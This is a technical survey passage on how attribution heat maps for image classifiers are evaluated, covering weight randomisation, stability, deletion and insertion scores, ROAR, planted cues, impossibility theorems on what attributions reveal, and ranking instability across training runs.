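*Playing the Network Backward* also compares what happens inside the network. It describes the backward calculation as a set of routes from the output to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures the distance between the routes of the trained and randomised networks. The routes changed from the first randomised layer onwards, even where the maps kept some of their structure. The calculation therefore depended on the weights, but adding up the routes into one number per pixel removed some of that dependence, which cannot be recovered from the map alone.

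*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks, including two vision transformers, and found that maps depended more on the learned weights if the network had been pretrained. An attribution method that passes the check on a pretrained network may therefore fail it on one trained from scratch.

### Adding a constant to every picture

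Some changes should leave a map unchanged. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on digits with brightness from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The adjusted network has the same weights and gives the same output for each shifted picture as the original gives for the unshifted one, so they argue that the maps should be identical.

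Plain gradients pass because the slopes do not change. The gradient multiplied by the picture fails, since the pixel values have changed. For integrated gradients, the result depends on the baseline. Take a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and an average slope of 2:

| Baseline | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $(0.8 - 0) \times 2 = 1.6$ | $(-0.2 - (-1)) \times 2 = 1.6$ |
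| All zeros | $(0.8 - 0) \times 2 = 1.6$ | $(-0.2 - 0) \times 2 = -0.4$ |

The value of a black baseline changes from 0 to −1 with the encoding, so the attribution stays the same. A baseline of zeros is black in one encoding and white in the other. In a real network, the slope in the last cell could also differ, because the path has changed.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. Integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the pattern appeared in the map, because a uniform baseline does not contain it. If the user adds the same pattern to the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is unchanged, every point on the path corresponds to an original one, and the maps agree. The test therefore mainly shows that the baseline has to represent the same picture after every preprocessing step, and is less of an objection to integrated gradients itself.

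### Small changes to the picture

Changes to a picture that are too small to see can also alter its attribution map while the prediction stays the same, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* describes. Integrated gradients on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is a simple example, because a small change in the inputs can make the credit jump. People can also manipulate maps deliberately, so a map supplied by someone with a stake in the result needs independent checking.

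Stability alone doesn't show that a map is good, because an edge detector is fairly stable but ignores the classifier completely. Random noise passes the weight test even though it is as unstable as a map can be. The two tests therefore complement each other, since each detects a defect that can help a map pass the other.

The usual stability score, called maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the picture changes by no more than a set amount. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, measured it on ImageNet for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Lower values mean more stable maps:

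| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.477 | 0.336 | 0.351 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.350 | 0.256 | 0.339 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.204 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.299 |
| Occlusion | 0.000 | 0.467 | 0.494 |

Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies made the maps more stable on all three networks. Two other results need caution. Kowsar and colleagues attribute occlusion's perfect score on ResNet-50 to its fixed sliding window, but the window was also fixed on the other two networks, where occlusion was among the less stable methods. They also found SmoothGrad less stable than the plain gradient it averages. *Playing the Network Backward* found the opposite on ViT-B/16, with scores of 0.597 for SmoothGrad and 1.290 for the plain gradient. It used 50 noisy copies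 instead of 25 and slightly stronger noise, so the settings may matter as much as the method.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of the picture and uses the resulting maps to certify pixels. Instead of an average score, it gives a guarantee that no change to the picture below a stated total size can alter the certified map. The guarantee covers only stability, so a certified map still has to pass the weight test.

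## Scoring maps by removing and restoring pixels

A map can depend on the trained weights and still rank the wrong pixels first. Deletion and insertion scores test this ranking. If the top-ranked pixels drive the output, removing them should quickly lower the class score, and restoring them should quickly raise it. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both scores along with RISE to test maps without relying on human outlines.

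### How the two scores work

The deletion score of a map takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact picture and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the next few pixels in the map's ranking to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the same order that deletion removes them, so a large area is good.

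Take Model A, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, at $(1, 1, 1)$. Removing pixels in the order 1, 2, 3 gives the outputs 1, 1, 0, 0. Straight lines between these points enclose an area of $\frac13 + \frac16 = 0.5$. The order 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 1, 1, 0 and an area of about 0.83, so the score correctly prefers the map that ranks the ignored pixel last. The table adds Model B, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and insertion from a black picture:

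| Order | Model A, deletion | Model A, insertion | Model B, deletion | Model B, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The order 1, 3, 2 wrongly puts the ignored pixel ahead of $x_2$. Only deletion detects this in Model A, because restoring $x_1$ alone brings the output back to 1. Only insertion detects it in Model B, because removing $x_1$ alone brings the output to 0. Reporting both scores therefore makes sense.

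The best possible deletion score is 0.50 for Model A and 0.17 for Model B, so scores are comparable only between maps of the same model on the same pictures. The score also depends only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so RISE's map of Model A, which gives the ignored pixel 3/4, scores the same as the Shapley map, which gives it 0. Occlusion's map of 0, 0, 0 doesn't rank the pixels, so its score depends on how the program breaks ties.

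Petsiuk and colleagues used a different filler for each score. For insertion, they added pixels to a blurred image, because a sharp-edged shape on a plain canvas can look like an object. An oval region might pass for a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings.

### RISE's results in 2018

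On ImageNet photographs, RISE had the best scores on both networks tested:

| Method | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window (occlusion) | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

The comparison favoured RISE, which ran the classifier at least four times as often per picture as LIME or the sliding window did. The insertion results are clearer than the deletion results, where RISE beat LIME on VGG16 by only 0.003, about as much as RISE's score varied between repeated runs.

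Petsiuk and colleagues also used the *pointing game*. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object, and the final score is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. On VGG16, RISE scored 87.3% on the Pascal VOC photographs and 50.7% on MS COCO. The runner-up, a method that passes the class score backwards through the network, scored 80.0% and 49.6%. On ResNet50, RISE scored 88.9% and 55.6%, behind CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which scored 90.6% and 58.4%.

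The pointing game compares the map with the object's position and doesn't test what the classifier does, so it measures localisation. A program that always pointed at the middle of the picture would score well wherever photographers centre their subjects. Large objects also make the game easier. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, the study of satellite and aerial pictures, notes that every possible map gets a perfect score if one type of land fills the frame.

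### What else makes the curve fall

Missingness bias can also make the curve fall. A control in the 2026 benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. The control integrates gradients along random directions and is meant to set a lower bound for the other methods. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, they report a deletion score of 0.082 for the control and 0.165 for Grad-CAM, so the control looks twice as good by deletion alone. Its insertion score is far worse, at 0.149 against 0.630. A likely explanation is that scattered zeroed pixels disrupt this kind of network wherever they fall, while Grad-CAM's smooth map removes one compact region and leaves the rest of the photograph looking natural. If so, much of the control's apparent success on deletion is due to missingness bias.

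The opposite can also happen. On breast ultrasound pictures in the same benchmark, the plain gradient had a deletion score of 0.915 on ResNet-50, meaning that the network's confidence in its original label averaged above 0.9 while the test removed the entire picture. This curve mostly reflects how the network treats empty pictures, so it is a poor measure of the map.

Changing the filler can reverse a ranking. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested four networks on wafer maps, small pictures that show which chips on a silicon disc are faulty. With pixels replaced by zeros, the attribution maps of a small vision transformer scored 0.221 and those of a ResNet18 scored 0.486, where lower is better. With pixels blurred instead, the scores were 0.693 and 0.559, which put the ResNet18 ahead. Zero means "no chip here" in these pictures, so it removes a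 defect cleanly, whereas blur can leave a smeared defect that the network still recognises.

Scoring RISE by deletion is also somewhat circular. RISE ranks pixels by how the classifier responds to pictures with some pixels set to zero, and deletion measures the same kind of response. Any quirk in that response affects both the ranking and the score, which favors RISE. Integrated gradients lacks this advantage because it never removes some pixels while keeping others. A good deletion score for RISE supports the claim that its ranking predicts the effect of blacking out pixels, which is narrower than the claim that it identifies the evidence in the intact picture.

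### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the effect of strange pictures by letting the network get used to them. Their test is called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture with the original network.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 10% or 50%, with the average colour.
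3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.

Lower accuracy is better because it means the map identified the pixels that carry the information. The test takes a lot of computation, and the study had to train 1,350 networks to cover 18 ways of ranking pixels, three datasets and five removal levels.

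When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The images therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because they were unlike the images it was trained on.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better under ROAR than a random ranking. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image with SmoothGrad made them worse. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance across the copies. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly under ROAR, even though the method satisfies its axioms. That study used the small CIFAR-10 images because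 the many retraining runs would have taken too much compute on ImageNet.

ROAR tests a retrained network, so these results do not show that the maps misdescribe the original one. Suppose pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ each reveal the label and the original network uses only $x_1$. A faithful map ranks $x_1$ first. When $x_1$ is removed, the new network learns to use $x_2$, so accuracy stays the same and the map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that information can be duplicated and measure accuracy at several removal levels so that a sudden drop can reveal it. In this example, though, accuracy drops only after both pixels are gone, so the drop does not show that the map was right to rank $x_1$ first. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the pictures, which is more useful for studying the dataset than for checking a particular classifier.

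Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed area also matters a great deal. They retrained networks on photographs of 200 bird species after removing either random single pixels or one random rectangle:

| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

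Neither ranking uses the classifier, yet the rectangle looks like an excellent explanation. A network can predict an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the content of a large hole.

Smoothing a map makes its top-ranked pixels clump together, which should improve its score. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring maps after computing them. Blurring lowered accuracy after retraining, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant that changes how the test removes pixels. Because blurring uses only the finished map, it cannot add information about the network, by the data processing inequality.

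They also prove that a map with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one that perfectly identifies the pixels the model uses. For example, suppose two pixels are on or off at random and the label equals the first. Half of a group of models rely on the first pixel and half on the second. If the map marks the pixel each model uses, removing that pixel erases the label information only half the time. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a better score because removing that pixel erases the information every time.

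This makes the 2018 result harder to interpret, because the maps that did no better than random pixels were grainy, and graininess alone makes a map do worse under ROAR. Deletion without retraining seems to have the opposite bias, at least on convolutional networks, where the scattered control beat Grad-CAM. Both tests should include a control with the same texture as the map, such as random rectangles for a smooth map, rather than always using random pixels.

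### Planting the answer

Maps can also be tested in a setting where the right answer is known in advance. A researcher can add a small pattern to the training pictures, make it determine the label, and train a classifier on them. If adding or removing the pattern in new pictures then switches the predicted label, the classifier uses the pattern, and a faithful map should rank its pixels first. The backdoor benchmark that favoured logits for integrated gradients works this way. Yona and Greenfeld's pictures that pair a digit with a shape are similar, since the training task determines which object matters.

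A planted cue in the data is not always the truth about the model, however. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial examples with 16 inputs,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four inputs contain any trace of $z$. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 inputs, in proportions given by $d$, and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each. They then removed inputs in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy soon fell. With retraining, it held until the informative inputs started to go, at 75%. Hooker and colleagues take this as proof that the test without retraining gives credit to a bad ranking.

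But the original linear model does use the twelve other inputs to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. For example, if $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about the label, but removing it leaves the noise in the output, so a faithful map has to mark it as important. The early fall in accuracy therefore at least partly reflected how the original model works, while ROAR correctly showed that four inputs are enough to train a good new model.

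In another planted test, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on artificial data with known answers and found that correlation between inputs also affected the quality of explanations, more than the choice of method did. LIME deteriorated most as the number of inputs grew. Their exact methods became infeasible beyond ten inputs, so the results provide little direct evidence about pictures with thousands of strongly correlated pixels. Tests that plant patterns in pictures are also limited, because the patterns are usually small and distinct. A method that finds a bright square may still fail to find evidence spread over an animal's fur.

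### Comparisons across networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks cover more kinds of network, and none of them has found a method that wins throughout. Kowsar and colleagues compared eleven methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of small medical pictures from the MedMNIST collection. Each cell below gives the insertion score and then the deletion score on ImageNet:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
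|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.187 / 0.086 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 / 0.083 | 0.406 / 0.142 | 0.360 / 0.067 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320 / 0.055 | 0.404 / 0.143 | 0.298 / 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501 / 0.058 | 0.493 / 0.150 | 0.397 / 0.068 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 / 0.038 | 0.390 / 0.068 | 0.307 / 0.065 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 / 0.165 | 0.525 / 0.138 | 0.384 / 0.248 |
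| Occlusion | 0.248 / 0.073 | 0.354 / 0.192 | 0.289 / 0.145 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all eleven methods but the worst deletion score. Guided IG had the best deletion score but ranked seventh for insertion. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad is the safest compromise between the two scores in the table. Occlusion's weak insertion scores may be partly due to its small patch of 10 by 10 pixels.

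The benchmark also averages each method's rank over six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability. Across all datasets, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP. Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 worsened from 2.67 on ImageNet to 7.78 on CT scans.

The overall ranks should be treated with caution because they differ between the paper and its supplement. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the paper ranks Grad-CAM first, but the supplement ranks Guided Backpropagation first, with an overall rank of 3.83 against 4.50 for Grad-CAM. Two of the six measures also have identical values in all the ImageNet results, so the average counts the same numbers twice. The individual insertion and deletion scores are a better guide.

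The industrial inspection study compared four networks on wafer maps. Deletion scores ranged from 0.221 to 0.544 with each network's usual explanation method, but only from 0.091 to 0.130 when RISE was applied to all four as a control, so most of the difference came from the explanation methods rather than the networks.

RISE lost that advantage on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects that the networks had to classify as defective or good. The usual method was Grad-CAM for the first three networks below and attention rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights across its layers, for ViT-Tiny.

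| Network | Usual method, deletion | RISE, deletion | Usual method, insertion | RISE, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

The method with the best deletion score differs from the one with the best insertion score on three of the four networks. The deletion scores may be high because a black hole in a picture of a metal nut looks like a defect, so blacking out the real defect does not necessarily make the nut look undamaged. Attention rollout overlapped best with the defects that people had marked, although it had the worst deletion score of the four usual methods. This comparison used only one training run per network.

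*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* tested how reliable the scores are. A reliable score should barely change after a slight disturbance to the picture or network, and should worsen after a disturbance that changes the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.79 and 0.68 for two stability scores, 0.60 and 0.56 for two faithfulness scores, and 0.52 and 0.51 for two localisation scores. A score that is reliable in this sense does not necessarily identify good maps. On two of the three datasets, the stability score with a reliability of 0.68 ranked random maps above all five real methods.

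The study also varied a faithfulness measure that removes whole segments of the picture. Removing the least important segments first, with the average colour as filler, gave a reliability of 0.75. Removing the most important first gave 0.64 with the same filler and 0.61 with black. Land cover explains part of this difference. In a picture of farmland, the network still gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.64 without the top-ranked half of the pixels, because the remaining fields looked much the same. The best explanation method again depended on the measure. Occlusion scored best on one faithfulness measure, and Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT tied for best on the other.

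### Methods that train on the score

Ra-NEM, the network that Møller and colleagues train to predict rankings, optimises insertion and deletion directly. Its results therefore show how far a method can raise the score when that is its only goal. The table gives insertion minus deletion on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so higher is better:

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
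| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |

Even a method built for this score ranked fifth of nine on VGG16. It did better than RISE on ResNet50 and integrated gradients on ViT, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The choice of fillers reversed the order of RISE and integrated gradients on ConvNeXt. In the main test, which deletes with zeros and inserts into a blurred picture, integrated gradients was ahead by 0.332 to 0.253. When Møller and colleagues repeated the test with noise, zeros or blur as the filler, RISE was ahead each time. They describe the ranking as stable, which is true across those three fillers but not between them and the main test.

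Ra-NEM also did well on a related measure, the share of the picture the test removes before the predicted label changes. On ResNet50 this was 17% for Ra-NEM, 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients. The measure again replaces pixels with zeros, one of the fillers used to train Ra-NEM, so it is not an independent check. A planted cue absent from Ra-NEM's training would be a stricter test.

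## What can be inferred about a model from its attributions

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that heat maps from integrated gradients and Shapley values, even when calculated exactly, can be no better than guessing for predicting how a classifier's score will respond to changes in an image. People often use heat maps for such predictions, expecting the score to fall when a bright region fades and to stay the same when a blank corner changes.

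### The theorem

Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls when pixel $j$ brightens slightly, and has only the attribution map to go by. Let $H_1$ be the set of models whose output rises and $H_0$ the set of models whose output falls. A test $h$ takes the map $\Phi(f, x)$ of model $f$ on picture $x$ and returns the probability of answering "rises". If the attribution method is complete and linear, every such test satisfies

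$$\inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f,x)) \;+\; \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f,x))\big] \;\le\; 1$$

Suppose a test uses an attribution map to predict whether a model's output rises or falls. Its success rate on the worst-case model whose output rises, plus its success rate on the worst-case model whose output falls, is at most 1. Someone who ignores the map and randomly answers "rises" 70% of the time already scores $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$, so no way of reading the map can beat such guessing on both kinds of model.

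The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The class of models is rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the picture with straight-line pieces of any slope elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this condition, since a network of ReLUs computes a function made of such pieces.
- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, at least some of the time if there are several baselines.

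The theorem limits what a user can learn from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. It does not show that the two axioms conflict, since integrated gradients satisfies both. Two works from 2026 describe it roughly that way, however. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, cite it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

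### Three models with the same attribution

The proof keeps the model fixed near the picture and bends it elsewhere until it produces whatever attribution one likes. A single pixel is enough to show this. Let its brightness be 0.8 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, and let the question concern brightnesses between 0.7 and 0.9. Each model below follows straight lines between the listed points:

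| Output at brightness | 0 (baseline) | 0.7 | 0.8 (picture) | 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Falling model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Flat model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

By completeness, the attribution is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ in every row. A reader who sees only this value has to give the same answer for all three models, and that answer will be wrong for at least two. Raising the output on the baseline to 0.8 would change all three attributions to −0.3 without changing any model's output near the picture.

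A model for pictures with many pixels can be a sum of functions of this kind, one for each pixel. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then give each pixel the change in its own function from the baseline to the picture, so the attribution map can take any values while the model's behaviour near the picture stays the same.

Some methods that lack one of the two axioms also cannot distinguish the three models in this construction. Guided IG does not guarantee linearity and one-pixel occlusion is not complete, but on a sum of one-pixel functions both still give each pixel the change in its own function. The plain gradient does distinguish the models, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0, because it does not depend on the baseline.

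### A wrong sign from an ordinary function

Attributions can mislead for a simple curve as well as for the three contrived-looking models. For example, let $f(x) = x^2 - x$, with input $x = 1$ and two equally likely baselines, $+0.8$ and $-0.8$. Negative values are normal in networks that subtract the average colour from each picture. The output is 0 at $x = 1$, −0.16 at $x = 0.8$ and 1.44 at $x = -0.8$. The baseline outputs average 0.64, so completeness requires an attribution of $0 - 0.64 = -0.64$.

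The slope at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1 = 1$, and raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. A user who sees the negative attribution might conclude that a higher $x$ lowers the output. The negative sign comes entirely from the baseline at −0.8, on the far side of the dip in the curve. With $+0.8$ as the only baseline, the attribution would be 0.16, which has the same sign as the slope.

How often an attribution has the wrong sign depends on the kind of function and the baselines. Consider functions of the form $ax^2 + bx$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope for 12.5% of these functions with a baseline of 0, 28.5% when attributions are averaged over baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, and 79% when they are averaged over baselines of −2 and 2. In the last case, a user would be right more often by assuming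 the opposite sign, but would need to know the family of functions to realize this.

### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with two tasks on trained networks, since training may not produce worst-case models. In the recourse task, the user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, as a rejected loan applicant might. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the output responds to the feature at all. On images, every attribution method they tested performed close to chance.

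These results show that the problem also occurs outside specially built functions, but the features in the image experiments were single pixels. One pixel among thousands usually has a tiny and erratic effect on the output, and almost everyone reads a heat map by region. Scores summed over a region can be steadier than the scores of its pixels, as Kapishnikov and colleagues found when they designed XRAI. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a bright patch over a dog's head correctly indicates that the head matters.

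The theorem extends to groups of features. One can build the same three models from a region's average brightness instead of a single pixel's brightness. The region's total attribution will again be 0.3, whether the output rises, falls or stays flat as the whole region brightens slightly.

However, questions about regions usually concern large changes, such as covering the region completely. If the question is what happens when the baseline replaces the region, the baseline lies within the range of interest and the theorem does not apply. Occlusion with the baseline as filler answers this question by definition. Integrated gradients and Shapley values still do not answer it, because they give Models A and B the same map even though removing $x_1$ lowers the output only in Model B.

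### Dividing a total and predicting a change

Another reply is that attributions were never meant to predict changes. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution, which splits one prediction into contributions, from a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone altered a feature. They consider confusing the two a major source of high-stakes misreadings. On this view, the −0.64 in the example is correct, because the output at $x = 1$ is 0.64 below the average output on the baselines.

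Anyone who defends the method with this reply concedes most of what Bilodeau and colleagues argue. Debugging a classifier, looking for shortcuts and advising a patient all depend on what would happen if something were different. Someone who uses a complete attribution for these purposes needs a further reason to think that the way it divides the total among the pixels also predicts how the output would change.

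One such reason would be that the model is smooth. Dividing a pixel's integrated gradients attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the average slope for that pixel along the path. In the three-model example this is $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. If the slope varied by no more than 0.3 along the path, it would be at least 0.075 at the picture, so the output would have to rise there. The argument fails for the falling and flat models only because their slopes change abruptly at 0.7.

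Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path to the image, which discards information about how the model responds to small changes in that image. A user can recover this information without extra computation by keeping the individual gradients. The last one is the slope at the image itself, and the earlier ones show how much the slope varied along the path.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this point into a general theory in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models someone considers possible and keep those that match the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if keeping only the models that would also produce it leaves a less complex set, where complexity means how well the models in the set could fit random labels.

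By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. The slope at one point rules out many functions, but the rest can still take almost any values a short distance away, so the set of possible functions is as complex as before. Gradients become informative if the model is known to have small slopes and little curvature. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

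Günther and colleagues propose that developers either disclose how smooth or simple their model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Their theory covers tabular data, and they leave images to future work, though they note that networks trained to resist small disturbances tend to have gradient maps that people find easier to interpret. Their standard is strict, because an explanation that is uninformative about a huge class of functions can still help with the much narrower range of models that training tends to produce. Nobody has yet described that range well enough to say when a map of an ordinary image classifier can be trusted to predict a change.

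### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and running the model on inputs that answer it. According to the 2022 preprint of their paper, such repeated evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the three-model example, running the model at brightnesses of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 answers the question.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a text marker in the corner of its chest X-rays affects a pneumonia classifier. A direct test could go as follows:

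1. Put a number in the question. For example, does the marker raise the predicted probability of pneumonia by at least 0.05 on average?
2. Take 200 scans with the marker and 200 without it, none of them from the training data.
3. Where the marker is present, paint over it with the dark background that surrounds it. Where it is absent, paste it in.
4. Run the classifier before and after each edit, and record the change for every scan.
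5. Make a control edit on each scan. For removal, repaint an empty piece of background of the same size. For insertion, paste in a meaningless shape that is as large and as bright as the marker.
6. Subtract the effect of the control edit, then look at the spread of the results and the number of changed labels as well as the average.

If pasting in the marker raises the probability by 0.12 and pasting in the meaningless shape raises it by 0.02, the difference of 0.10 is twice the threshold from step 1. The meaningless shape is a control, since any bright object in the corner might change the network's output. The spread across scans also matters, because an average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. With three versions of each of the 400 scans, the test takes 1,200 runs of the classifier, fewer than RISE needs for a single map.

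It helps to test both removal and insertion, because removing a feature may have no effect when another feature carries the same information. If the hospital's scans also have a distinctive border, the classifier may recognise them by the border, so its output may not change when the marker is removed. Pasting the marker into scans from elsewhere can still reveal an effect.

Direct queries also have limits, because they show the model's behavior only on the inputs tested, and its output can change sharply between them. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of brightness and the tests are spaced $d$ apart, the output at any brightness between two tests differs from the output at the nearest tested brightness by at most $Ld/2$. For most image classifiers, however, nobody knows a useful value of $L$. The edits can also introduce missingness bias, which is why the procedure includes controls.

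The larger difficulty is that someone has to think of the marker before testing its effect. An attribution map can help, since high attribution in a corner of the image is a good reason to run the test, even if the map can't be used to predict the result. It would be a mistake to skip the test just because the map shows little attribution there.

### Rankings that depend on the training run

Inferences from attributions apply to one fixed model. Retraining the classifier with a different random seed may produce a network that is equally accurate but uses different evidence. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect.

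Caraker and colleagues proved that it rules out a certain kind of feature ranking. They consider three properties:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every equally good model.
- *Complete*: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

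For the proof, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, and two equally accurate models output $x_1$ and $x_2$ respectively. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say $x_1$. A stable ranking must then put $x_1$ first for both models. But the second model uses only $x_2$, so the ranking is unfaithful for that model. Putting $x_2$ first would be unfaithful for the first model for the same reason.

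The theorem applies even when the features aren't identical, because it needs only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that correlated features produce such models under a symmetry condition. Swapping the two features must leave the data statistically unchanged, and swapping them inside a model must give another allowed model.

Their remedy is to average the attributions of many independently trained models. In the example, this gives each feature 1/2, and the tie makes the ranking stable but no longer complete. Because the average describes what models trained this way tend to use rather than what any one model uses, someone auditing the network that a hospital runs should give up stability rather than completeness.

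Most of the experiments used decision-tree models on tabular data. In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the ranking in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. Correlation alone therefore doesn't make a ranking unstable.

Averaging also took many models to work. For the most unstable pair, the order still flipped about 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. It never flipped with averages over 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so the same average may have been compared with itself.

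Attribution rankings were less stable for small neural networks than for trees on the same data. For the networks, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, against 37% for the trees. Recomputing one fixed network's attributions with different random samples made only 11% of pairs this unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks.

### How far this applies to pixels

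The logic of the result applies directly to images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. If two equally good classifiers rank two pixels of the same image in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both.

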